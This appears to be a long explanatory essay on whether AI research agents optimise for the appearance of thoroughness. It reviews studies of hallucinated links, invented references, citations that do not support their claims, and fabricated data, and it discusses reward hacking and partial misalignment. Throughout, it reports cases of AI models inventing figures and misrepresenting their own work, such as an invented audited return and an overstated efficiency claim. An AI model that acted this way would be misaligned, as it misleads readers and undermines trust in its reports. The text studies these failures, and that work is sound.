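# Optimizing for the appearance of thoroughness in AI research assistants

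## Research assistants and what a reader can see of their work

An AI research assistant is a program that searches the web or the scientific literature for a user and returns a written answer with citations. The more independent ones are called deep research agents. Such an agent takes a single question, plans the work, runs dozens of searches, opens pages and writes a long report. OpenAI and Google sell these agents, and academic groups have released open versions.

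Some of these reports look more careful than they are. They contain padding (text that doesn't help answer the question), cite sources that do not exist or that the agent never opened, or describe checks that never took place. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a paper on auditing such agents, cites an evaluation in which citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. One explanation is that training has taught the assistants to produce the signs of careful work, because the people and programs that judge reports respond to them. A competing explanation is that the assistants are not yet good enough at research, which would produce many of the same errors. Telling the two apart requires knowing something about how an agent works and how little of that work the reader sees.

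### One run, from question to report

An OpenAI tutorial for developers (2025) uses a request to research the economic impact of semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity, on healthcare systems around the world. An agent given this request works in a loop. The language model writes text. When the text contains a search command, the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the model's working text, and the model continues from there. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes an open agent of this type with four kinds of action: thinking, calling a tool, answering and citing. The log of this whole process is called the trace, and the reader of the finished report gets the answer and its citations.

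The agent starts with a plan. For semaglutide, it might split the question into drug prices by country and the hospital costs that treatment avoids. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, a help page for the consumer product, describes a plan that the user can edit before the research starts. In the version for developers, that review step is off unless the developer switches it on. A colleague who receives the report by email doesn't see the plan, and nobody can tell from the report alone whether the agent followed it.

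The agent then searches. *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's documentation for the developer version, estimates about 80 queries for a typical task. Each query returns a list of pages, usually with a short excerpt from each. The wording matters a lot because an agent that searches only for "semaglutide cost savings" will come across few papers that found no savings. The trace contains the queries and every result the agent passed over.

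An agent can open a promising search result or work only from the excerpt shown in the results. OpenAI's current guide to its web search tool lists separate log entries for running a search, opening a page and looking for a phrase within a page. But the citation in the answer includes only the page's address, its title and the citation's position in the text. Readers therefore can't tell from the citation whether the agent read the source closely or saw only an excerpt.

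Google's cost estimates give a rough idea of how much the agent reads. A typical task takes in about 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 50–70% are cached, meaning the system has already processed them once. That leaves roughly 75,000 to 125,000 tokens of new text. If a full-length scientific paper is 10,000 tokens long, the agent could have read around ten papers in full, or excerpts from many more. If its report cited 40 papers, it would not have read them all in full.

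As results come in, the model writes notes on what it has found and what to look for next. Errors can enter these notes without being apparent in the final text. For example, the model might shorten "may reduce costs in patients with diabetes" to "reduces costs". Google's developer version sends summaries of this intermediate reasoning only on request. OpenAI's tutorial described the process as "abstracted away" for users of ChatGPT, while developers could retrieve reasoning summaries, search queries and any code the agent ran.

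The written report, including any account of method, is the only product that the reader sees in full. The model generates a sentence such as "we reviewed 60 studies" in the same way as the rest of the report, and the sentence may not match the log. A reader can follow the link in each citation, but the link does not show which passage the claim is based on, or whether the agent wrote the claim before looking for a source. OpenAI's tool can also return the complete list of addresses that the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of citations, but the developer has to request it.

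Access to the trace would settle some of these questions, such as whether the agent opened a given page, but not whether the page supports the claim. Rasheed and colleagues point out that logs record queries, retrieved papers and executed code without linking particular claims to their evidence. Outsiders also often have no trace to inspect. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research, mostly in computing. Code was released for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's random choices) that an outsider needs to reproduce a run.

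### Thoroughness and its signs

A thorough agent finds and reads the relevant sources, checks its claims against them, and admits what it could not establish. The reader cannot see most of this work. They see signs of thoroughness, the visible features that people associate with careful work, such as length, the number of citations, headings, and a described method.

When people wrote all the reports, signs of thoroughness were fairly good, though imperfect, evidence of it, because assembling forty references by hand takes time and some of that time usually went into reading. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu et al., 2026), a study of how peer reviewers check citations, notes that references added as an afterthought can inflate a paper's apparent credibility. It also cites an earlier estimate that 80% of authors had not read the full text of papers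 they cited. A fair assessment would therefore compare an agent with ordinary scholarly practice as well as with the ideal. But a language model works much faster than a person, and can write forty plausible references in about a minute whether or not it has read any of them.

These signs can still help a reader use the report. OpenAI's tutorial tells its example agent to include specific figures and inline citations, and it suggests asking for headings and tables. Admitting gaps is also part of being thorough, but it makes a report look less complete. Google advises users to tell the agent to say when figures are projections or unavailable "rather than estimating", which suggests that the agent doesn't reliably do so unprompted.

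### Why checking costs more than looking

In ten minutes, a reader can look over a hypothetical report on semaglutide with 40 citations and see that the headings are sensible, the figures specific and the links plentiful. Checking the report takes longer. The usual unit is the claim–citation pair, which is one statement and one source cited for it. For each pair, the reader has to open the source, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim, including any qualifications. At eight minutes a pair, 40 pairs take five hours and twenty minutes, 32 times as long as looking the report over. Google expects its agent to finish most tasks within 20 minutes. If the research took the full 20 minutes, checking it would take 16 times as long.

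A spot check takes less time but can easily miss bad citations. Suppose that 4 of the 40 citations fail to support their claims and the reader picks 5 at random. The chance of picking only sound ones is (35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37), or about 57%. More often than not, forty minutes of checking would wrongly reassure the reader.

In a pilot study for *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that one deep research report can contain hundreds of checkable statements and that a single difficult one can take hours to verify. They then recruited PhD-level specialists to verify 40 sampled claims per report. The reports answered the specialists' own research questions, and full pay depended on passing hidden tests, which were claims with known answers. Four out of five of these claims contained a planted error. Working without assistance, the specialists judged only 60.8%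 of the hidden claims correctly. If they were scored only on whether they correctly judged each claim as supported or unsupported, they missed somewhere between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. An ordinary reader would presumably do worse than these specialists, who were motivated and working in their own fields.

Most readers do not try to check citations. Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 peer reviewers in AI and human–computer interaction, whose job includes assessing how a paper uses its sources. The reviewers tended to trust citations until something looked wrong, and they skipped those in background sections if the surrounding argument seemed reasonable. "I don't have time to review every reference paper," one explained. Another thought that three to five out of a hundred citations might really matter. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but a wrong citation placed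 where reviewers rarely check has a good chance of going unnoticed.

The effort needed to check research varies. In an experiment reported in *FactReview* (2026), students with reviewing experience took 95.6 minutes per paper unaided and identified 5.6 issues on average. With a report from an AI tool that gathers evidence for and against a paper's claims, they took 24.8 minutes and identified 9.4. These times exclude the tool's preparation of the report. Rasheed and colleagues propose measuring "audit effort" as the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim. They would call an agent auditable only if verification takes far less effort than generation.

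### Proxies, graders and training

When checking takes this much work, developers judge reports by a proxy, a stand-in for what they want that is easier to measure. The proxy can be the number of citations, a user's rating, or the score from a model grader (a language model that scores or compares answers).

A grader often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. In the scheme that Shao and colleagues use, the grader marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

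score = (sum of weight × mark over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights).

A semaglutide rubric might give three points for stating the yearly cost per patient, two for comparing at least two countries and one for discussing long-term savings. If an answer earns marks of 1, 0.5 and 1 on these criteria, its score is (3 + 1 + 1) / 6, or about 0.83. The grader bases this score only on the final answer, not on the reasoning or searches, although the full training reward also includes small separate terms for searching and citing. When scoring against the rubric, the grader is therefore in much the same position as a human reader. A country comparison that the agent invented could earn the same marks as one it found, unless the criterion itself contains the right figures.

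Scores like these matter because developers train on them. A base model is trained only to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by training it to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by adjusting it toward answers that people prefer or that earn a high reward (preference training and reinforcement learning). If the reward is a proxy for quality, this second stage trains the model to do well on the proxy.

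The name for the resulting failure is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define it as what happens when optimizing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal version compares two policies, meaning two ways of behaving, π and π′. Writing J₁ for the expected true reward and J₂ for the expected proxy reward, the pair of rewards is hackable if some π and π′ exist such that

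J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In one of their examples, a robot's owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true values are 1 and 2. The same reversal occurs when a research assistant is rewarded for citation counts, since a report with 40 unread sources scores higher than one with 12 sources that the agent read and understood.

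Skalse and colleagues prove that when all possible policies are considered, including those that act partly at random, no proxy is safe in this sense unless one of the two rewards is constant. This test is strict because a proxy fails if a bad reversal exists anywhere, even though training may never reach it. They also describe a common pattern in which the true reward rises with the proxy at first, then collapses as the proxy keeps climbing, so early training on graded reports could bring real improvement. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. By that standard, training that adds some padding but also brings much better sources is not reward hacking, because the report is still better on balance.

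### Three tests for the explanation

The claim that an assistant optimizes for appearance is a claim about causes. It should pass three tests:

1. The sign occurs without the substance. Citations, length or a described method turn up where the reading or checking did not happen.
2. Those who judge reports reward the sign. Users, paid raters or model graders give higher marks to a report that has it, even when the substance is no better.
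3. Training or selection on those marks produces the behaviour. Selection here includes keeping the best-scoring of several drafts, or releasing whichever version of a model users rate higher.

Inability alone can lead a research assistant to produce signs of thoroughness without the substance. Rasheed and colleagues describe how search by textual similarity returns papers that mention the same treatment and the same symptom, whether they confirm the effect or refute it. An agent that misjudges such a paper will cite it for a claim the paper does not support, even if the agent was never rewarded for citations. They regard this flaw as built into the architecture, which seems too strong for an agent that then opens the page and reads it.

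A model may also produce signs of thoroughness by imitation. A base model is trained on many scholarly paragraphs that end in a reference, so it may write text that looks like a reference before any training with rewards. Judges might like the result, but their approval would not have caused it. To establish the cause, researchers need to compare, for instance, the same model before and after that training, or two training runs that differ only in whether references are rewarded. The direction of the errors is weaker evidence. Inability should sometimes make a report look worse than the work behind it, as when the agent forgets to cite sources it read, whereas optimizing for appearance should produce errors that mostly make the report look better than the work.

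If the explanation does pass all three, the behaviour counts as partial misalignment. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intended. It is partial here because the model may cooperate in nearly everything else and pursue a stand-in goal, a report that looks thorough, only in work that is hard to check. This involves no hostile plan. Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents in general optimize for completing the task over preserving the truth. Their example is The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. Its task was to reduce the computation needed for training while keeping accuracy. Its method used 23% more computation, but its manuscript claimed improved training efficiency because accuracy was higher. A reward for finished-looking papers or poor judgement could explain this.

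## Citations to sources that do not exist or do not support the claim

A citation in a research report can fail in four main ways. The page may have gone offline, or the model may have made up the address. The page may also load but cover a different subject, or cover the right subject without supporting the claim. A reader can spot a dead link with one click, though finding out whether it ever worked takes longer. Noticing that a page is irrelevant takes a glance. It takes longest to notice that a relevant page doesn't support the claim.

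If agents cite sources mainly for show, failures should be rare where a reader would easily notice them and common where checking is slow. Researchers have found roughly this pattern, although some systems from 2025 also failed surprisingly often in ways that are easy to notice. But an agent that finds pages well and reads them badly would produce the same pattern. The measurements are therefore most useful for estimating the gap between the two failure rates and for a few hints about its cause.

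### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the web addresses that AI systems cite lead to a page. They took some of their data from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research questions in Chinese and English whose creators had already gathered reports from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of these systems: the deep research agents from Google and OpenAI, and eight search-augmented models, which search the web and answer without an agent's long loop of planning and reading. They also put 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, and gathered 168,021 addresses from the answers. They report 53,090 addresses for the ten systems from DeepResearch Bench, but their counts for each system add up to only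 23,269, so the larger number probably includes systems that they left out of the analysis.

Their software requested each page and treated an error message or a failed connection as a dead link. They made an exception for error code 403, which usually means that a site is blocking automated visitors. They then looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive that stores copies of web pages. If the archive held a copy from any date, they classed the link as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. If it held none, they classed the link as hallucinated:

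hallucinated links = dead links − dead links with an archived copy.

By this rule, the share of links that were hallucinated ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across systems, and the share that were dead for either reason ranged from 5.4% to 18.5%. When the links are pooled by type of system, 10.7% of the deep research agents' links were hallucinated, compared with 4.8% of the search-augmented models' links.

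That comparison mostly reflects Google's agent, which supplied 73% of the agents' links and had the 13.3% rate. OpenAI's agent, at 3.5%, did better than six of the eight search-augmented models. Rao and colleagues suggest that errors may build up over an agent's many steps, but two products whose rates differ almost fourfold are weak evidence about agents in general.

Google's agent cited an average of 113.1 addresses per question, and 13.3% of them were invented, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent cited 41.2, of which about 1.4 were invented. Adding stale links brings the totals to about 21 and 4 dead links per report. Someone who spent a minute or two clicking ten random links in a typical report from Google's agent had roughly an 88% chance of finding at least one dead link. A developer could check every link automatically, and Rao and colleagues built a tool for this purpose.

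An agent that gets its addresses from a real search index should sometimes cite pages that have since disappeared. About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent had an archived copy. For four smaller OpenAI models, none did, and Rao and colleagues conclude that those models had made up every dead address they cited. Their conclusion rests on only about 110 dead links. The archive could also have failed to recognise the addresses because of how the four products write them, which would produce the same result.

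### Whether 3–13% is a lower bound

Rao and colleagues call their figures for hallucinated links "conservative lower bounds". This seems too strong, because their rule can err in both directions. A made-up address counts as stale if it happens to match an archived page, and it may not count as dead at all if it leads to a website's generic page. Both errors make the estimate too low. But a real page that went offline before it was archived counts as hallucinated, which makes the estimate too high. They concede this in a footnote.

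Rao and colleagues' other reasons for the label give it little support. They left out links that returned code 403, but when they reopened a sample of these in a full browser, 99.7% belonged to working sites, so leaving them out hid almost no dead links. Their main count also treated failed connections as dead, but about half of these pages were live or merely blocked in the same browser test. Nobody has measured how often the archive misses the kinds of obscure pages that research agents cite. The figures are better read as approximate, a word Rao and colleagues use when discussing limitations.

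The 168,021 addresses in the second collection are weaker evidence about invention, because Rao and colleagues took them from the search tools' records rather than the written answers, and a search tool returns addresses from an index. About 8.2% were dead, ranging from 5.4% for business questions to 11.4% for theology, and much of that may reflect how quickly pages disappear in each field. The rate can also change substantially depending on how one website's links are counted. Reddit, which limits automated visits, accounted for 18% of GPT-5.1's addresses. GPT-5.1's dead-link rate is 8.5% if all the Reddit links are counted as live and 26.7% if they are all counted as dead. Spot checks suggested that they were live.

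All of these models came out in 2025 or earlier, so the rates describe products that their makers have since replaced.

### References made up from memory

Many reports also name their sources by author, title and journal. To check such a reference, a reader has to search for it, and a search that finds nothing may only mean that the database is incomplete. Without a search tool, models invent these references far more often than links. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three chatbots for ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, with search switched off, and explicitly told them not to fabricate any (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). Two specialists checked all 300 references and found that 28.3% matched no existing publication (8% of those from DeepSeek-V3, 27% from GPT-5.3 and 50% from Grok-4). Another 26.7%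 had errors in details such as the author or year. Three of the 85 invented references came with an identifier that led to a real publication, so a reader who only clicked the link would have been wrongly reassured.

Fabrication in computer science looks worse, at least under test conditions. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025 for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in 40 areas of the field. Half of the about 332,000 usable references had titles that matched nothing in the databases or on the web, and a manual check of 400 of these confirmed 392. The share of unmatched titles ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Hunyuan-A13B, a small model from Tencent, and was 51% for GPT-5. It also rose with the supposed publication date, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. That rise makes sense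 if the models generated the references from their training data alone, which would have contained little about the newest papers.

Turning on online search and step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. Xu and colleagues infer that fabrication reflects a basic limitation in the models' knowledge of the literature. But models do much better when the prompt includes the records they can cite. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) tested 11 models this way. No model had more than 1.2% of its citations match none of the records, and Claude Opus 4.8 had only 0.09%. Perhaps the models in the *GhostCite* experiment had access to search but still wrote most of their references from memory.

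Tools may also be more likely to invent references when users ask for more of them. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study of four cardiology topics, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, 17% of its total, all of them after the eleventh item. Nine were on a single topic, where the list was supposed to have 22 articles. The model may have run out of real papers it could find and filled the remaining places with invented ones. That topic was also new and broad, though, so the length of the list may not have been the only cause. A deep research agent told to cite 30 sources could also invent some to reach that number.

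*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations from ten models, attributes all the fabrication it found to the request for citations. The models gave no formal citations in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for them. This is limited evidence, because a model that gives no references can't invent any. It would be more useful to compare requests that a model can satisfy with real papers to requests that it can't.

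Evidence on full research agents in medicine is mixed. *Deep Research Agents*, a viewpoint article by Wong, Ong and colleagues (2026), reviews several small evaluations. In one, Keplinger and colleagues (2025) had five agents write a review of the dermatology literature. About 95% of the references from OpenAI's agent led to an identifiable publication, and about 70% were correct in every detail. Between 47% and 50% of the references from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent and Perplexity's agent had fake authors or titles. Wong and colleagues also ran a query about cancer biomarkers through OpenAI's agent, checked every citation in its table of evidence, and found no errors, though a single query doesn't establish an error rate.

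*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, published in October 2026, found that every chatbot tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical service, returned invented citations, usually in its first response. Wong and colleagues' claim that the latest models have "largely solved" the problem of blatantly fabricated references was premature for the tools that many people use.

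### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in the scientific literature. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched two large bibliographic databases and then Google Scholar for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and removed entries that did not look academic. Some genuine references always fail to match because of misspellings or gaps in the databases, so they used the rate of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess. This method can estimate how many references are invented without determining which ones are.

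By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server used mostly in mathematics, physics and computer science. It was 0.21% on bioRxiv, the equivalent for biology, 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law, and 0.27% in journal articles from PubMed Central. The literature is so large that these rates add up to an estimated 146,932 nonexistent references in 2025, assuming the trends to August continued. Most affected papers contained only a few nonexistent references among real ones, which makes the fakes harder to spot than a wholly invented bibliography.

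Language models are the most likely cause of the nonexistent references, though the evidence is correlational. Areas of research with more signs of AI-assisted writing had more of them (a correlation of 0.44), and the same relationship held for individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the spread of AI search tools and research assistants may explain the timing, but they have no record of which tool produced which reference.

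Xu and colleagues used software to check the references in 56,381 papers from machine-learning and security conferences. It flagged 2,530 references, which 16 research assistants spent about a month examining. They confirmed that 739 were invalid, of which 136 had wrong details and 603 were references nobody could trace. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. Invented references also appeared before ChatGPT. One of the study's examples is a 2022 security paper that cites a conference talk missing from that conference's proceedings.

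The rise seems to have continued into 2026 in at least one field. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts include only the cases that the researchers could verify. In one example, the title and conference were real, but every author was wrong and the page number was impossible. A reader who searched only for the title would have found a real paper and might well not have checked the other details.

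Authors and reviewers could have caught many of these references but often did not check them. In a survey of 94 researchers by Xu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not inspect references thoroughly. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. These figures reflect how well people check references, not how often an assistant invents them.

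### Relevant pages that do not support the claim

A real source may still fail to back the claim. Zhao and colleagues regard this as more common than invention and harder to detect. The clearest comparison of the different kinds of failure comes from Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*. They placed 14 models in a research agent with web search and gave it questions from two sets, 130 in total. Software then extracted the claim–citation pairs from each report and fetched the pages. Each pair went through three checks:

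1. Does the link open?
2. Is the page on the same topic as the claim?
3. Does the page support the facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

Software checked whether each link opened, and a model graded whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 94% of links opened and over 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of citations passed the support check. A model can do well on the first two checks and poorly on the third. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% of its pages were relevant, the second-highest share among the 14 models, but only 47.7% of its citations passed the support check, which put it tenth. About 46 in every 100 of its citations therefore led to a relevant page that did not adequately support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on support, at 76.8%.

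Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2% for support, well below its predecessor, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. Each model may also have answered as few as 30 questions, because the shares of questions for which models produced a cited report are all multiples of one in thirty, and several of those shares are impossible with 130 questions.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study that traces citation errors to particular steps in an agent's work, gives an example of a source that supports only part of a claim. An agent wrote that the accounting firm PwC had announced a $1 billion investment in AI over three years, and that this was about 0.5% of its annual fee income. It cited PwC's press release, which supports the first figure but not the second. A reader who opened the press release would see the $1 billion in the headline and probably stop checking.

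Onweller and colleagues would give a sentence like this a zero, the same score as one that the source contradicts. Their grader fails a claim if the facts on the page are contradictory, missing or uncertain. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, is more informative because it separates full support, partial support, contradiction and insufficient material, and it doesn't count a failed attempt to fetch a page as contradiction. It also checks separately whether the cited source supports the claim and whether the claim is true, since other evidence can confirm a statement that has the wrong citation. Some of the failures that Onweller and colleagues count are probably sentences that were mostly right, or true sentences with the wrong source.

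Studies using other methods have also found large gaps between claims and their cited sources. In the dermatology evaluation that Wong and colleagues describe, nearly all of the sources cited by OpenAI's agent existed, but more than half of its cited statements contained at least one subtle inaccuracy or misrepresentation of the source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a finding by Wu and colleagues (2025) that about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. The rate depends on the model, the subject and how strictly the checker reads, but in each case a working link was weak evidence that the source supported the claim.

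### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues tested whether an agent that does more research supports its claims better. They limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, mostly searches and page visits. The table gives the share of citations that passed the check for support.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
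| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

From two calls to 150, support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. (The "42%" drop in the paper's abstract is the average of these two numbers, so it is also in percentage points.) Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were relevant. The report from 150 calls probably cited more sources, and to a reader who only opened the links, it would have looked as well sourced as the report from two.

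Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. They suggest that a model with more sources in its context is more likely to mix up where each fact came from. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate overload from changes in what the reports claimed. An agent with 150 tool calls may attempt detailed comparisons that are harder to get right than the few simple statements an agent with two might write. To test overload fairly, researchers would need to request the same claims at each number of tool calls.

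Grader errors could also explain part of the fall. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to its first 5,000 characters for the relevance check, but they do not say whether they did the same for the support check. If they did, the grader would have received only about an eighth of a 10,000-token scientific paper, enough to recognise the topic but often not enough to find a particular number. A page with the supporting fact further down would then pass the relevance check and fail the support check. Deeper searches may turn up more long documents, so this error could grow with search depth and produce the pattern in the table.

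The software also applied each citation to the uncited sentences just before it, which could have a similar effect. This can be fair, since writers often put one reference at the end of a passage. But the agent's own reasoning, or a sentence linking two findings, could then count as a failed citation. Longer reports may contain more such sentences, and the two models may place their citations differently. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the grader by reviewing 50–100 of its judgements, but they report no error rate for it at any depth.

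If true support never changed and the grader made no mistakes at two tool calls, it would have had to reject 62 of every 79 sound citations from GPT-5.4 at 150 calls, which seems unlikely. For Claude Opus 4.6 it would have had to reject 22 of every 80, which is easier to believe. The figures at two calls, 78.6% and 80.0%, may also be unreliable, because the paper gives no citation counts or margins of error for this experiment and samples as small as 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5 would produce them. GPT-5.4's support also fell unevenly, by 33 points between 2 and 10 calls, 9 between 10 and 100, and 20 between 100 and 150. The safest reading is that more searching did not improve support for either model and probably reduced it for GPT-5.4.

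### Newer models and possible causes

Most of these measurements predate the leading models of December 2026. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), from November, is a partial exception. It tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and others, but on a narrower task. The researchers asked each model whether anyone had already studied a given research question. Coders then recorded how closely each cited paper matched the question, according to the model's answer. If the answer overstates the match, the paper does not support the claim, even though it is real and on the right subject.

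When the models checked these claims in a separate step, they rejected 25 of 28 wrong ones on one set of questions, with live search and excluding GPT-6 Astra's answers. So recent models still make this kind of error, but they can often recognise it when checking is their only task. The sample is small, and the coders were language models, so their agreement doesn't guarantee that they were right. Still, the result counts against the simplest version of the inability explanation, in which a model cites a paper wrongly because it can't tell what the paper shows. It doesn't show that training rewarded the error. Judging one claim against one paper is easier than keeping track of dozens while writing a report, and the models may have skipped the check only because nobody asked for it.

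Research on models' inner workings gives a similarly incomplete answer. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied a model that answers from retrieved passages and found that its decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A model could therefore add a citation because that kind of sentence usually has one. It might have learned this from scholarly writing, rewards for citing, or both.

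Some errors make a report look less careful than the work behind it. In another case from *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, one part of an agent wrote a note citing Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 letter to shareholders. The part that assembled the report paraphrased the note and dropped the citation. Errors like this fit the inability explanation, but one example doesn't show how common they are.

Links might also hold up better than claims because developers can automatically test every link in a report and remove the dead ones, whereas someone or something has to read the source to check whether it supports a claim. An agent's links could therefore improve even if its training had never rewarded reports for looking well sourced. The gap between working links and supported claims meets the first test for optimizing for appearance, that the sign occurs without the substance. But the gap is equally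 compatible with poor reading, imitation of scholarly prose, and developers fixing the faults that are easiest to find.

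## Unread sources, invented work and padding

A report can pass every link check and still misrepresent the research behind it. It may contain a figure the agent made up, a citation to a page it never opened, an account of checks it never ran, or the same point repeated in three chapters. To find these problems, a reader needs the agent's trace, some knowledge of the subject, or the patience to read the whole report closely.

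### Invented substance

In a report comparing three investors, the Chinese model Kimi K2 wrote that Duan Yongping's family fund had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year between 2003 and 2023. Duan invests privately, and detailed records of his returns are generally not public. The task called for authoritative data, and the model could have replied that it had found none.

*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), by the phone maker OPPO's AI Agent Team, sorts the failures in about 1,000 reports from research agents into 14 types. The most common, at 18.95% of all failures, was plausible invented content, such as methods, data or case histories that make a report seem rigorous.

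The tasks came from FINDER, the team's expanded version of the 100 questions in DeepResearch Bench. To build DEFT, its list of failure types, the team had five language models read records of nine agents' runs, along with a model-written report on what had gone wrong in each, and name the failures they found. The team merged names with similar meanings and dropped rare ones, which left 51 names. Over three more rounds, it condensed these into 14 types, while three experts labelled samples of the records and discussed their disagreements. It then grouped the types into reasoning, retrieval and generation failures.

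The 18.95% is a share of failures, not of reports or claims. If an agent stopped making other kinds of error, its share of invented content would rise even though it invented nothing more. The team's scores allow a rough conversion. For each group of failures, an agent's score is

S = 100 × cos(E/100 × 90°),

where E is the number of errors over 100 tasks. Kimi K2 scored 20.28 for generation, the group that includes invention and padding, which corresponds to 87 errors. Google's agent scored 89.80, which corresponds to 29. Across all the systems and groups, the scores work out to about two errors per report. If 18.95% of these were inventions, and no report counted twice, a little over a third of the reports contained invented content.

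That estimate probably overstates what ordinary users see, because FINDER's tasks make invention more likely. One question in DeepResearch Bench is about how the need for closure, a person's wish for definite answers, affects belief in misinformation. FINDER's version requires a research paper of at least 6,000 words, with methodology and results sections and 30 or more peer-reviewed references. Another task requires interviews with five to eight industry experts. An agent that can't interview anyone has to admit it, leave the interviews out or make them up.

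The models that looked for failures also made mistakes. The team prints a sample failure report in which Gemini 2.5 Pro lists "Obsidian Bases" as software the agent had invented. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2025) announces Bases as a new core feature of the note-taking app on August 18, 2025. Gemini also dismissed two dates in July 2025 as future events. Its training data presumably ended before then, so it mistook recent facts for inventions. The OPPO team found good agreement between human experts and a grading model, but reported it only for the three broad groups, so it is unclear how reliably either could recognise invented content.

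The team calls this type "strategic content fabrication", which implies a motive, but a motive is hard to establish from the records of each run, which were all its coders had. They did find that agents tended to invent content when they had also failed to gather enough outside information, which suggests that agents invent to fill gaps. Inability could explain why the information was missing, but not why Kimi K2 made up an audited return to one decimal place. Imitation of financial writing might explain that.

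Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, tested six agents for invented claims. They reconstructed the agents' runs from what each product displays, split the notes and reports into single claims, and compared each claim with its cited pages. If those pages did not support a claim, they searched everything else the agent had retrieved. They counted the claim as misattributed if they found support there and as fabricated if they did not.

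Between 10% and 15% of claims were fabricated by this definition, and 7% to 21% were misattributed. OpenAI's agent had more fabricated claims (14.6%) than misattributed ones (7.5%), while an open agent from Salesforce had the opposite pattern (10.6% and 21.4%). A true statement the model remembered from training would count as fabricated, because nothing in the run supports it. The tasks were also unusually hard, because Zhan and colleagues selected 75 questions on which two other agents had gone wrong most often and added 25 that had no answer. Their claim checker was 87.3% accurate on a standard set of scientific claims, so its error rate is about as large as the rates it measured.

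### Sources the agent did not read

Most of the evidence on unread sources is indirect. To count them directly, researchers would have to match each citation to a log of the pages the agent opened. In one case, a model answering a question about mRNA vaccines reported efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a record number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, but the record belongs to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

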